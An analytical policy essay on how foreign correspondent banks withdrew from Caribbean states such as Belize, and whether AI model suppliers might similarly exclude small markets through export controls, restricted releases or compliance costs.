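FATF had not listed Belize when large foreign banks closed most of its banks' accounts in 2015 and 2016. Market exclusion can also happen this way, with suppliers leaving a country whether or not it is listed, and almost every Caribbean country has experienced it to some degree. Between 2011 and 2022 the region lost about half of its links to foreign correspondent banks. Most payments still went through, but many cost more, and they depended on fewer banks. Correspondents seem to have left mainly because small accounts did not earn enough to pay for the required checks, which fear of American penalties helped make expensive.

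### How many links disappeared

The most complete figures come from the payment messages that banks send over SWIFT. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), used to publish yearly counts of active correspondents based on these messages. CPMI (2023) counts a foreign bank as a country's active correspondent if the two exchanged at least one payment message. Regional totals add up these links between banks and countries, so a New York bank that deals with both Barbados and Grenada counts twice in the Caribbean total. The table covers payments sent from each region.

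| Region | Links in 2022 | Change since 2011 | Change, US dollar links only | Countries the average country reached directly, 2011 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 1,596 | −52.1% | −50.7% | 34.7 → 18.8 |
| Melanesia (including Fiji and Vanuatu) | 564 | −62.6% | −76.0% | 59.2 → 29.0 |
| Polynesia (including Samoa and Tonga) | 292 | −54.0% | −65.5% | 27.5 → 14.8 |
| Western Africa | 2,216 | −22.5% | −29.6% | 39.6 → 35.4 |
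| Northern America | 8,709 | −19.4% | −19.1% | 102.4 → 89.2 |

Most of the Caribbean's loss came after alarm about the withdrawals had peaked. The yearly figures imply a fall of about 21% from 2011 to 2016 and a further 39% from 2016 to 2022, and the 10.1% drop in 2022 was the steepest of any year. CPMI then ended the series, having met its commitment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. A speech that the BIS published in November 2025 still used the figures for 2011 to 2022.

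The numbers for individual countries are less dependable. One CPMI table shows Saint Lucia losing 57% of its correspondents between 2011 and 2022, while another shows a loss of 17%. For Montserrat, one table shows a 20% fall and the other a 47% rise.

Countries that lost correspondents usually sent at least as many payments as before, with the remaining links carrying more traffic. From 2011 to 2022, the number of payments rose by 52% in Barbados, 55% in The Bahamas and 170% in Jamaica, but fell by 27% in Belize.

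Few countries are completely cut off from international payments. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, used banks' deposits with one another to map which countries could pay which in 2018. Of nearly 46,000 pairs of countries, at least 14% had a direct link, another 74% could connect through a third country, and 6% needed two countries in between. Eight places could not receive payments by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. The map misses links between countries that do not report to the BIS, so it may slightly overstate isolation. It also can't show whether an intermediary bank would agree to pass a payment on.

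### Belize loses its banks

Belize, with about 400,000 people, had recently improved a poor record on money laundering. In its 2011 evaluation, it received poor ratings on 38 of the 49 recommendations then in force. In November 2013 the regional body, CFATF, called on its members to take countermeasures against Belize. The government then passed the missing laws, and CFATF ended its special follow-up of the country in May 2015 (Vasquez 2017, *Assessing the Impact of the De-risking on Remittances and Trade Finance*).

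The closures sped up just as the pressure from CFATF ended. Foreign banks closed 22 of the 31 correspondent accounts in the Belizean banking system during 2015 and early 2016, according to a study by IMF economists, *Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean* (Alleyne, Bouhga-Hagbe and colleagues, 2017). Caribbean Trade Law's *Correspondent Banking concerns raised in IMF’s Staff Report on Belize* (2016) names Bank of America as one of the banks that left. The largest locally owned bank lost all its correspondents. The offshore banks, which serve only foreigners, lost 13 of their 15 accounts. A Canadian-owned bank with 19% of the system's assets lost none.

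The IMF's *Toward a Better Understanding of Macro-Financial Linkages* said the losses had reached "systemic proportions". In March 2016, only two banks, with 27% of the system's assets, still had correspondents that offered a full service. The central bank tried to help the affected banks by sending some payments and clearing cheques through its own foreign accounts. It then lost two of its own five correspondents, including one it had used for this.

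The correspondent banks that withdrew gave no specific reasons. This made replacements harder to find, because a prospective correspondent wants to know why the last one left, and the Belizean banks could not say.

At one bank, the fee for a wire transfer rose from about US$100 in 2015 to US$300 in 2016. Transfers that used to take less than a day now took several days. Banks closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and stopped sending wires for members of credit unions, because correspondents objected to "nesting", where one institution sends payments through another's account. Deposits at the offshore banks fell by more than 20% in the year to March 2016.

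Vasquez interviewed bankers, importers and exporters in September 2016. The traders who struggled most were those who used the cut-off banks or had no foreign-currency account of their own. Some interviewees reported more dealing in cash and on a parallel currency market. Others paid foreign suppliers by credit card, after card companies raised some customers' limits enough to allow it. Vasquez had too little data to estimate the total damage.

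In Belize, the value of payments through correspondent banks fell by about 8%, from 260% of GDP in 2015 to just under 240% in 2016. IMF staff had estimated that output would be about 1% lower than otherwise if 10% of cross-border payments disappeared, and about 5% lower if 70% did. Belize's decline was much closer to the 10% scenario.

### How access returned

By 2017 every bank in Belize had at least two correspondents again, though many of the new ones offered only wire transfers. Chow and El Khoury (2018) report in *Belize Selected Issues Paper* that the value of payments recovered from US$4.3 billion in 2016 to US$4.5 billion in 2017. The wire fee, which had tripled, fell to US$30–40, well below its original level.

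The replacements were smaller and less well known. Between mid-2015 and the end of 2017, the number of very large correspondents serving Belize fell from five to two, while the number of others rose from 10 to 17. Belize had more correspondents after the crisis than before, so a simple count would miss much of what changed. Some of the new correspondents had thinner capital than the Belizean banks that relied on them. Two smaller banks handled about half of the country's dollar payments in 2017, while a small bank and a payment company together handled about 90% of its euro payments.

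The most important newcomer was a British bank that acted as an intermediary between the Belizean banks and a large American one. It inspected the Belizean banks on site and vouched for their controls, so the American bank could carry their payments again without doing all the checking itself.

Part of the offshore business did not recover. Domestic banks handled a growing share of payments, but offshore banks kept losing accounts, and one lost its largest correspondent in late 2017. These losses mattered little to a Belizean shopkeeper, except that offshore banks had also lent money within the country.

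Over a longer period, Belize's losses look less unusual. CPMI gives two figures for the fall in Belize's correspondents from 2011 to 2022, 46% and 54%, and the regional average lies between them. Belize stood out because so many accounts closed within about a year, before its banks could arrange alternatives.

### Was the damage limited?

Alleyne and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the effect on Caribbean economies had "so far been limited", because most banks either had several correspondents or replaced the ones they lost. In a 2016 IMF survey, only 5 of 14 countries reported a fall in the total number of relationships over five years, and most rated the economic impact as low or moderate. The survey excluded offshore banks, which had suffered most. In a survey by the Caribbean Association of Banks, 58% of responding banks had lost at least one correspondent.

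Rice and von Peter report that the World Bank's 2018 study of eight emerging economies also found a limited impact. Banks and money-transfer firms in those economies were managing with fewer and sometimes more expensive correspondents.

In the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union, a group of small islands that share a currency, correspondent banks' fees doubled or tripled in some cases. Saint Lucia's locally owned banks paid 30–40% more over five years, and some raised their customers' fees for foreign payments by about 25%. Yet the available figures showed no clear rise in the cost of sending money home to the Caribbean.

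The IMF reached its conclusion before most of the decline, so it needed retesting. IFC Review's *Is De-risking Waning*, published in 2018, warned that any further loss of correspondents "could be catastrophic to commerce". By 2022 the region had lost roughly another 30% of its links, but the payment counts show no catastrophe. However, nobody seems to have repeated the IMF's survey with the later figures, and the counts exclude payments that customers gave up trying to make.

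*Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, follows individual exporting firms in emerging Europe whose local banks lost correspondents, and so shows effects that national averages can hide. The firms' exports fell significantly, especially at small and medium-sized firms. Higher domestic sales made up only part of the loss, so revenue and employment fell too, and some firms closed. The most exposed countries also exported less of the affected products, which shows that competitors with better-connected banks did not replace all the lost exports.

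The same could have happened to some Caribbean exporters without showing up in GDP. But the region earns much of its foreign income from tourists, who often pay by card. In the IMF survey, countries reported trouble with cheques, wire transfers and trade finance but none with card payments. Exporters paid by wire transfer, such as rum distillers, were therefore probably more exposed than hotels.

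### When an account is not worth keeping

Suppose an American bank earns $60,000 a year from the account of a small Caribbean bank, but spends $80,000 a year reviewing the Caribbean bank's owners and controls and following up suspicious payments. (These figures are invented.) The account loses $20,000 a year, so the American bank closes it, even if the Caribbean bank is honest.

Penalties raise the bar further. If the American bank sees one chance in a thousand each year that the account will lead to a $50 million penalty, it should allow another $50,000 for that risk. The account then has to earn more than $130,000 to be worth keeping. In general the bank keeps an account if

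R > C + pL

where R is the yearly revenue, C the cost of the checks, p the chance of a penalty and L its size.

The usual explanations for the withdrawal involve different terms in this sum. A small account has a low R, stricter rules raise C, and bigger fines raise L. If the Caribbean bank's own controls are weak, the American bank has to check more and still runs a greater risk, so both C and p rise. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators also made banks hold more capital, and many large banks wanted a better return on it, so they closed accounts that earned only a little more than they cost.

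The same calculation explains why so many banks found replacements at a higher price. Ignoring penalties, a correspondent that charges $25,000 more makes $5,000 in profit on the first account, which is hardly worth a large bank's attention but may interest a small one. The British intermediary in Belize lowered C for the American bank behind it by doing much of the checking.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

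Banks cited business strategy and profits more often than compliance when explaining why they withdrew. In a 2017 Financial Stability Board survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% of banks gave a change of strategy as a reason for ending relationships, about a third mentioned unprofitable accounts, and 22% mentioned compliance or reputation. The 22% probably understates the effect of anti-money-laundering rules, since the cost of the required checks can also make an account unprofitable.

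The US Treasury reached a similar view in its April 2023 de-risking strategy, which named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. It listed foreign banks with few transactions among the customers most often affected. It said compliance costs and fear of reputational damage matter largely because they reduce profits. The Treasury helps write and enforce the rules, so it has some interest in emphasizing profits.

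Officials and bankers disagree most about penalties. The Treasury has pointed out that regulators settle 95% of violations without any fine, and that the few very large fines followed failures lasting more than five years. On those figures, a careful bank is very unlikely to be fined, but the loss can be enormous, and the bank acts on the risk it perceives. The best evidence that enforcement matters again comes from emerging Europe. In *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, Borchert, de Haas and colleagues used an unexpected change by the American regulator. Because the change had nothing to do with how exporters in the region were doing, it helps to separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of a weak local economy.

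Weak controls in the countries that lost accounts explain some of the withdrawals. Rice and von Peter compared countries' losses between 2012 and 2018, when the average country lost about 24% of its correspondent banks. Countries that FATF repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more. Short periods on its grey list had little or no effect. Places with a reputation for corruption lost more, as did offshore centres, though the difference for offshore centres disappeared once the analysis included measures of risk and compliance.

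Alleyne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between Caribbean countries' grades on the older FATF standards and their loss of correspondent business. One country with good grades on every standard still saw a large fall in payments. The two results are compatible if correspondents avoid countries with very bad reputations but largely ignore smaller differences. A Caribbean government that raises a few grades from "partially compliant" to "largely compliant" may therefore see no benefit in its dealings with correspondent banks in New York.

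Belize still had weaknesses after CFATF ended its follow-up. Its offshore regulator had licensed 236 financial firms by 2017, most of them with no physical presence in the country, and did not supervise them properly. It often could not find out quickly who owned the companies registered there. Yet one large American bank that closed other Belizean accounts kept those of the central bank and one commercial bank. That bank, at least, was choosing between customers, so its closures may not be de-risking in the strict sense.

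Risk alone can't explain the regional pattern. Western Africa, where several countries have spent time on the grey list, lost 22.5% of its links, while the Caribbean lost 52.1%. Faster growth may have helped African countries, but it can't account for much of the gap. Both the IMF and the BIS studies found that correspondents stayed longer where economies were expanding. However, the IMF estimated that an extra percentage point of annual growth went with only half a percentage point more correspondents over 2011–2015.

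After allowing for other differences, neither study found that small countries lost a larger share of their correspondents than large ones. The explanation based on low profits could still hold, because a correspondent earns its money from each bank's account, and a small bank's account can be just as unprofitable in a large country. Neither study had data on individual banks, but the IMF's case studies of The Bahamas and Saint Lucia suggest that small independent banks were the ones that lost accounts, while local branches and subsidiaries of large foreign banks could use their parents' links. Small states are exposed mainly because so many of their own banks are small.

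Part of the withdrawal had no local cause. Correspondent links fell by about 20% worldwide between 2011 and 2018, and virtually every country lost some. The IMF's statistical model, which allowed for growth, size, sanctions, banking crises and offshore status, explained less than a quarter of the variation between countries. Small accounts and expensive checks together explain more of the evidence than any rival theory, but nobody has managed to measure how much of the cost comes from penalties and how much from ordinary caution.

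### CIBC sells its Caribbean bank

In May 2026 the Canadian bank CIBC agreed to sell its 91.7% stake in CIBC Caribbean to Butterfield, a Bermudian bank. CIBC Caribbean (2026) put its combined assets with Butterfield at about $29 billion. According to Virgin Islands Platinum News' *CIBC Signs Deal To Exit Caribbean Market* (2026), the price was US$1.6 billion, with $1 billion in cash and $600 million in shares that would give CIBC about 22% of Butterfield. The outlet reports 52.1 million shares, which would make each worth about $11.50, but it may have mistaken a share price of $52.10 for the number of shares, which would then be about 11.5 million.

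With this sale, CIBC is largely leaving the Caribbean market as an owner. But like Scotiabank's sale in Belize, it is not de-risking, because the customers keep their accounts. CIBC's chief executive, Harry Culham, said the sale would free capital for the bank's "highest strategic growth priorities". Many correspondent banks gave much the same reason for closing accounts, so de-risking has to be distinguished from other withdrawals by whether customers lose the service, rather than by the bank's motive.

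They still could, indirectly, because CIBC Caribbean will no longer have its Canadian parent's network. It will depend on links that Butterfield has or can negotiate, perhaps including some with CIBC, which would have a stake in Butterfield's success.

The price also shows that a market can be worth more to a bank's owner than to a correspondent. Butterfield is buying the income from deposits, loans and fees across the region, while a correspondent earns little beyond payment fees.

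## Whether AI suppliers would withdraw from small markets

An AI company earns little in Barbados, much as correspondent banks did in Belize. If it reasoned as they did, it would weigh that income against the cost of checking its customers and the risk of a penalty, and then stop serving the island. This prediction depends on five premises, all of which hold at least roughly for dollar payments:

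1. A few suppliers control access to the service.
2. Those suppliers answer to their own governments for what distant customers do.
3. Serving each country or customer has a fixed cost.
4. Small markets bring in too little to cover that cost.
5. Customers who lose the service cannot replace it.

AI companies earn little from small markets, and only three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) make the strongest models on general sale. The Caribbean has almost no AI industry of its own to replace them, and the Caribbean AI Task Force puts the number of AI-native businesses there in single digits. But serving one more country costs an AI company very little, and a customer who loses one model can usually get another. Liability is harder to judge, because American export controls have begun to make AI companies responsible for who their customers are.

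No documented case has come to light of an AI company leaving a small state because of a foreign rule.

### Which small states the suppliers serve

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the places they serve. OpenAI has one list for its API, which businesses use to build a model into their own software, and another for its chatbot, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. The table compares these with Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for its Gemini API.

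| Place | ChatGPT | OpenAI API | Claude | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 independent members of CARICOM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 independent Pacific island states, from Papua New Guinea to Tuvalu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aruba, Bermuda, Cayman Islands | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anguilla, British Virgin Islands, Montserrat, Turks and Caicos Islands | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cook Islands, Niue, Tokelau | No | No | No | Yes |
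| French Polynesia | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cuba, Sint Maarten | No | No | No | No |

The companies seem to choose places by whether they are sovereign states rather than by how profitable they would be. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people and hardly any industry, is on all four lists, while Cayman, whose huge fund industry would make it a far more profitable market, is on only two. The companies probably started from a standard list of countries, removed those under sanctions or with hostile governments, and gave little thought to territories.

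The lists do not follow FATF's judgements either. Haiti, which FATF has grey-listed, is on all four lists, and so is Trinidad and Tobago, which the EU classes as high-risk.

Staff at a Cayman fund administrator can use ChatGPT, but the Cayman Islands are not on OpenAI's list of places where it supports its API, and OpenAI may block API accounts there. This is inconvenient for the administrator, but it can still build on Gemini.

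Suppliers can also leave small markets out by accident, which is a different problem from withdrawal. In *Google AI Studio / Gemini API Unavailable in Réunion Island*, a post on Google's developer forum, Marcade complained that the service was blocked in Réunion although it worked in the rest of France. Google's staff passed the request on, and Marcade wrote again months later because nothing had changed. Réunion is now on the list of supported locations, but French Polynesia, which another user raised in the same discussion, is not. A small place has few developers to notice such a mistake, and a large company has little reason to fix it quickly.

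### What it costs to serve one more country

Google's list includes Heard Island and McDonald Islands, an uninhabited Australian territory near Antarctica. Google would not have added the territory if each new place cost it money.

A correspondent bank has to review every respondent bank, however few payments the respondent sends, whereas an AI company sells most of its service online to customers who pay by card for what they use. A customer in Grenada who sends a thousandth of the traffic of one in London uses roughly a thousandth of the computing power. According to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, the company's global service sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity, at no extra charge. A small state loses out only if it wants the processing done nearby, because none of the regions Anthropic names for local data storage is in the Caribbean or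 the Pacific islands.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht makes the best argument that access will narrow anyway. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, so its makers sell it to everyone, but advanced models run on scarce chips, so each new user displaces another. Leicht therefore expects suppliers to weigh the revenue from a new market against the cost of complying with its laws. Scarcity is a good reason to expect higher prices and rationing, which should hurt customers who cannot pay, whatever the size of their country. The case that small countries in particular will lose out is weaker, because they use so little computing power that cutting them off would free almost none.

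Ordinary banking problems could still limit access to AI. Paying for AI requires a card that works abroad, and OpenAI blocks users who pay with a method from a place it does not support, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. A firm in Barbados that used a card issued in the British Virgin Islands could lose its account.

### Launches that companies withheld from Europe

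AI companies do hold products back from whole markets, but the clearest cases involve the EU, one of the world's richest. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its iPhone AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and it released them there the following spring. Meta also paused its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, and launched it there in March 2025. It also withheld its multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

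Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delays, since delays put pressure on lawmakers. Their complaints were also mostly about the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, with the AI Act in the background. Still, the pattern is the reverse of what the banking record would suggest, because having no demanding law made up for having hardly any customers. An earlier list in Google's *Available languages* included Anguilla, Barbados, Cayman and the Cook Islands, but not Austria, Belgium or Bulgaria. When Anthropic opened its chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, people in Dominica and Kiribati could use it but Canadians could not, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries, but still no Canada*.

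A small state would lose that advantage if it wrote a demanding law of its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI company earns $10 a year per resident before local legal costs, and that complying with a country's own AI law costs it $1 million a year. The EU's 450 million people bring in $4.5 billion, so the company complies. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, brings in $2.8 million, which is still enough. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000, brings in only $500,000, so the company would do better to leave.

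This complicates the task force's warning against "copy-paste governance". A law copied from the EU may be unworkable for a small administration, but suppliers can comply with it cheaply by sending Barbados the documents they prepared for the EU. A law designed for local conditions would require new paperwork. Access would suffer most under a copied law that kept the duty to appoint a local representative, because every supplier would have to find and pay someone on the island.

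### Answering for distant customers

American banks fear penalties for payments made by people they don't know. The EU's AI Act gives American AI suppliers no similar reason to fear penalties over Caribbean customers, because it does not cover, for example, a Bridgetown hospital's use of an American model.

AI companies have started to behave more like banks on matters of national security. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said that Chinese firms had been getting around its ban through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, and it extended the ban to cover them. This fits the definition of de-risking quite well, since it excludes a whole class of customers because of who controls them, regardless of how each one uses the product.

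Cayman and the British Virgin Islands are the Caribbean territories most at risk, because a great many Chinese groups register their holding companies there. To apply the ban, a supplier has to find out who really owns a customer, and FATF has told the British Virgin Islands to make its ownership records more accurate. If checking is slow, a supplier could refuse every company registered there. Nothing suggests that any supplier has done so. Anthropic's list omits the territory, but it also omits Montserrat and Tokelau, so the omission probably has a more ordinary explanation.

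American law may give suppliers another reason to withdraw. Just Security points out that the debate over export controls has focused on chips and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) and mostly ignored models' answers. If the government treated those answers as exports, an AI company would have to worry about every foreign user, much as a correspondent bank worries about every payment.

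### American control of chips and models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. The United States and 18 close allies could buy them with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including most of the Caribbean, were in the middle tier, where each country was limited to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A single buyer could import about 1,700 a year without a licence, and those did not count towards the cap.

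The cap would not have constrained a small island, because 50,000 such chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw very roughly 70 megawatts, close to half of Barbados's peak electricity demand. The allowance for small orders mattered more, because it let buyers order chips without applying for a licence.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The withdrawal also ended a planned control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Harvard Law Review notes. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists what might replace it, including worldwide licensing with no tiers and an end to the exceptions for small orders. That combination would be bad for small states, because a licence application takes about as much work for 20 chips as for 20,000, and a seller might not bother with it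 for an order of 20.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. It promotes packages of American chips, models and applications that groups of companies assemble for foreign buyers with help from federal lenders. Official US policy is therefore to sell more AI abroad, which makes a general withdrawal less likely. But packages on this scale suit governments planning data centres, and a Caribbean health ministry that wants one tool for its hospitals would be a very small customer.

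### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, built on the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations to find security flaws. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

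Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality as people used them. A bank in Bridgetown therefore lost Fable 5 on the same evening as banks in London and Chicago. The US government dropped the export controls on 30 June in exchange for security commitments (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026), and users worldwide began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

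The practical damage was probably small, because few people can have come to depend on a model within three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. In Belize, by contrast, banks lost accounts they had used for years, and some banks had no other accounts.

The episode also differs from de-risking in its cause, because Anthropic objected to the order and gained nothing by obeying it. It shows how fast a government can cut off supply, but it doesn't show that suppliers want to leave small markets. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order a "standardless export letter", and a court might have limited it if the dispute had gone on. But a small state could not have counted on such a ruling or done much to speed it up.

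A second order of this kind could be worse for foreigners. In June, American customers lost the models too, so they had strong reason to want a quick settlement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Once a supplier has such controls, it can cut off foreigners alone. It would also have a fixed cost for each country for the first time, because it would have to set up its system to recognise that country's passports.

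Other releases that summer favoured customers the US government had approved. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. The arrangement is officially voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a government review of up to 30 days, under an executive order that expressly states it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. A firm in Kingston has to wait for access whether the review is voluntary or required.

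A delay of a few weeks is a nuisance for most users. It would amount to exclusion only if each new model were much better than the last and competitors elsewhere already had it. Leicht expects something like this, with American security agencies getting access first, then trusted American firms, then companies that pass strict identity checks, and everyone else months later. Leicht proposes that countries host American data centres in return for guaranteed access, but few small islands have enough electricity to do so.

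### Who gets the restricted models

Small states are already among the last to get access to the most capable security models. These models can find software flaws faster than nearly all human experts, so they are useful both to banks' security teams and to criminals attacking banks. Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

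All of CARICOM has fewer than 20 million people. A central bank in the Eastern Caribbean could be essential to every resident of several islands and still fall far below that figure. This is the closest parallel in AI to the exclusion of small banks, because the supplier can vet only so many customers and starts with the biggest. The EU also had to wait. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos in June.

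It is not publicly known whether any government or bank in a small state has joined the programme. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The announcement does not bar small states, and the company said it intended to widen the programme's geographical reach and open a separate route for organisations with specific defensive tasks. After the June order, however, it restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations first, and partners abroad had to wait for further talks with the government.

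Small states get some protection indirectly. Many of the participants maintain software that others rely on, so a bank in Bridgetown benefits when its supplier finds and fixes a flaw. The bank still has to install the fix promptly, and outsiders are unlikely to examine software written locally for a tax office or a land registry. The IMF has warned that developing countries, which have fewer resources, may be disproportionately exposed to AI-powered attacks, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026).

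Good relations with Washington may not help much. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that siding with a supplier's government brings benefits but does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Its argument concerns middle powers, which have far more to bargain with than Dominica.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with banking is that anyone can download a good open-weight AI model and keep it. The maker of such a model has published its parameters, so others can run it without the maker's continuing consent. Dollar payments, by contrast, require an American bank to hold the dollars, so a Belizean bank that copied all of its correspondent's software still could not pay a supplier in Miami.

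Open-weight models are also a good fallback. Leicht puts DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of such models, six to nine months behind the frontier. There was no gap on the task that caused the June order. When Anthropic tested the one exploit in the Amazon report, both Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce it.

Many customers have already switched to Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, these models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so the share among hospitals and banks is surely lower. But the growth shows that switching is practical, and a supplier that knows its customers can switch has less reason to abandon them and less power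 over them.

Running such a model on an island takes money and skill. A server with eight data-centre chips, about the minimum for the largest open models, costs a few hundred thousand dollars. It draws around 10 kilowatts, or about 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary price in the Caribbean, the electricity costs about $26,000 a year. A health ministry could afford this, but a firm with 12 employees could not. American companies design most of these chips, so the US government would still control part of the supply.

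Most users would rent an open model from a hosting company abroad, which is much cheaper than running it themselves but brings back some dependence on foreign suppliers. They could still move the same model to another host, whereas only Anthropic and its cloud partners can supply Claude. Smaller open models run on an ordinary office computer and are good enough for drafting letters or sorting documents.

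Support is the harder problem. If the Bridgetown hospital runs its own model, its own staff have to test it, secure it and repair it at any hour. The data-protection office and the banks are trying to hire the same engineers who could do this work.

The capability gap matters least for routine work and most for security. A model some months behind the best can probably sort patients as well as a hospital needs, but a bank relying on such a model is worse off when attackers use the newest ones.

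Political pressure could narrow the choice further, since the leading open models are Chinese. The White House left open models out of its AI framework, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that attention has turned to what the administration will do about Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's service from government devices in early 2025. A Caribbean bank has a further reason for caution, because its American correspondent could ask which AI systems it uses and object to them. There is no evidence yet that correspondents ask this, but if they did, small banks would probably drop the Chinese models long before any law required it.

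Even so, a downloaded model keeps working if relations worsen. Makers can stop publishing new versions or restrict a licence by territory, as Meta did when it denied EU companies the right to use its multimodal Llama models directly, but neither step removes a copy that someone already has. For ordinary uses, this defeats most of the argument from banking. A small state that lost every American model would still have others to use, though they would be slightly worse and slower to set up.

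### When the buyer leaves instead

Caribbean firms could also lose customers because of AI rules, and open-weight models would not help with that. From December 2027, the German retailer that pays a company in Kingston to screen job applications will have to worry about the AI that company uses. It may decide that a contractor closer to home is less trouble.

The premises taken from banking hold better here than for AI suppliers. A regulator can easily reach the retailer and fine it. Checking a contractor's AI costs about the same for a small contract as for a large one. The retailer can easily find other contractors, while the company in Kingston may have only a few European clients.

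When a retailer compares a Caribbean contractor with a Polish one, only the extra cost of checking the Caribbean firm matters, because a Polish contractor that uses AI needs checking too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company in Kingston is 10% cheaper than its Polish rival but costs €20,000 a year more to check, since the retailer's lawyers don't know Jamaican law and would struggle to recover damages there. The retailer would save €100,000 on a €1 million contract and keep the Kingston company, but on a €100,000 contract it would save only €10,000, less than the extra cost of checking, and would move the work to Poland. Small contractors would lose business this way even if their AI was sound.

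The Kingston company has options that a Belizean bank did not, because a bank cannot handle dollar payments without dollars. The company can promise to screen German applications without AI, though it may then no longer be cheaper. Alternatively, the retailer can give the company access to a tool it has already checked, which removes most of the cost at once.

There is no known documented case of a European client dropping a Caribbean contractor to avoid checking the contractor's AI. This is weak evidence that contractors are safe, because the high-risk duties have not begun and nobody seems to be collecting such cases. The cases would also be hard to recognise, because clients seldom explain why they let a contract lapse, and many will leave Caribbean call centres in the next few years simply because AI can do the work.

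## Whether early compliance works as a competitive signal

A company in Kingston that worries about losing German clients over AI could prepare its compliance documents before anyone asks for them. Dawgen Global, a Caribbean consultancy, recommends this, arguing that acting early costs less than a rushed fix, builds trust, and lets firms sell their AI as safer than their competitors'. Dawgen also sells AI audits, so it has a financial interest in this advice. Small states' experience of financial de-risking gives some support to the more modest claims, that preparation can save money and keep customers, but it offers very little evidence that these states won business from rivals by complying early.

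### Three claims in one

Brown (2026), Dawgen's chairman, makes much the same case in *From Compliance Burden to Competitive Edge* for money-laundering rules, data protection and ownership records, and cites Belize as proof that the investment pays. Chan (2025), in *ASEAN firms can’t afford to ignore EU’s AI Act*, likewise told South-East Asian exporters that firms which audit their AI early will stand out in markets that value trust. Officials like the idea too. When the EU took Jamaica off its money-laundering list in 2025, the foreign minister, Kamina Johnson Smith, said the decision strengthened the country's investment climate, according to WiredJA (2025), a Jamaican news site.

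These arguments run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Early compliance is cheaper than late compliance. This requires only that the rule arrives roughly when and as expected.
- Early compliance prevents exclusion. This requires that banks or buyers would otherwise leave, and that compliance is enough to keep them.
- Early compliance attracts business from rivals. This requires outsiders to look at two states or firms, notice that one has complied, and conclude that it is the better one to deal with.

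Only the claim about rivals depends on a compliance signal, meaning costly, visible compliance that is supposed to show outsiders who is lower-risk.

### When a signal works

The economist Michael Spence worked out the conditions under which a signal works in the 1970s, using education as the example. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) sets out his argument. Employers can't see which applicants are productive, but they can see who has a degree, and studying takes less effort for productive people. Even if a degree teaches nothing useful, as Spence assumed, productive people will study and others won't if the extra pay for graduates is enough to justify the effort for productive people but not the greater effort for everyone else. Employers then find that graduates are more productive, so they keep paying them more.

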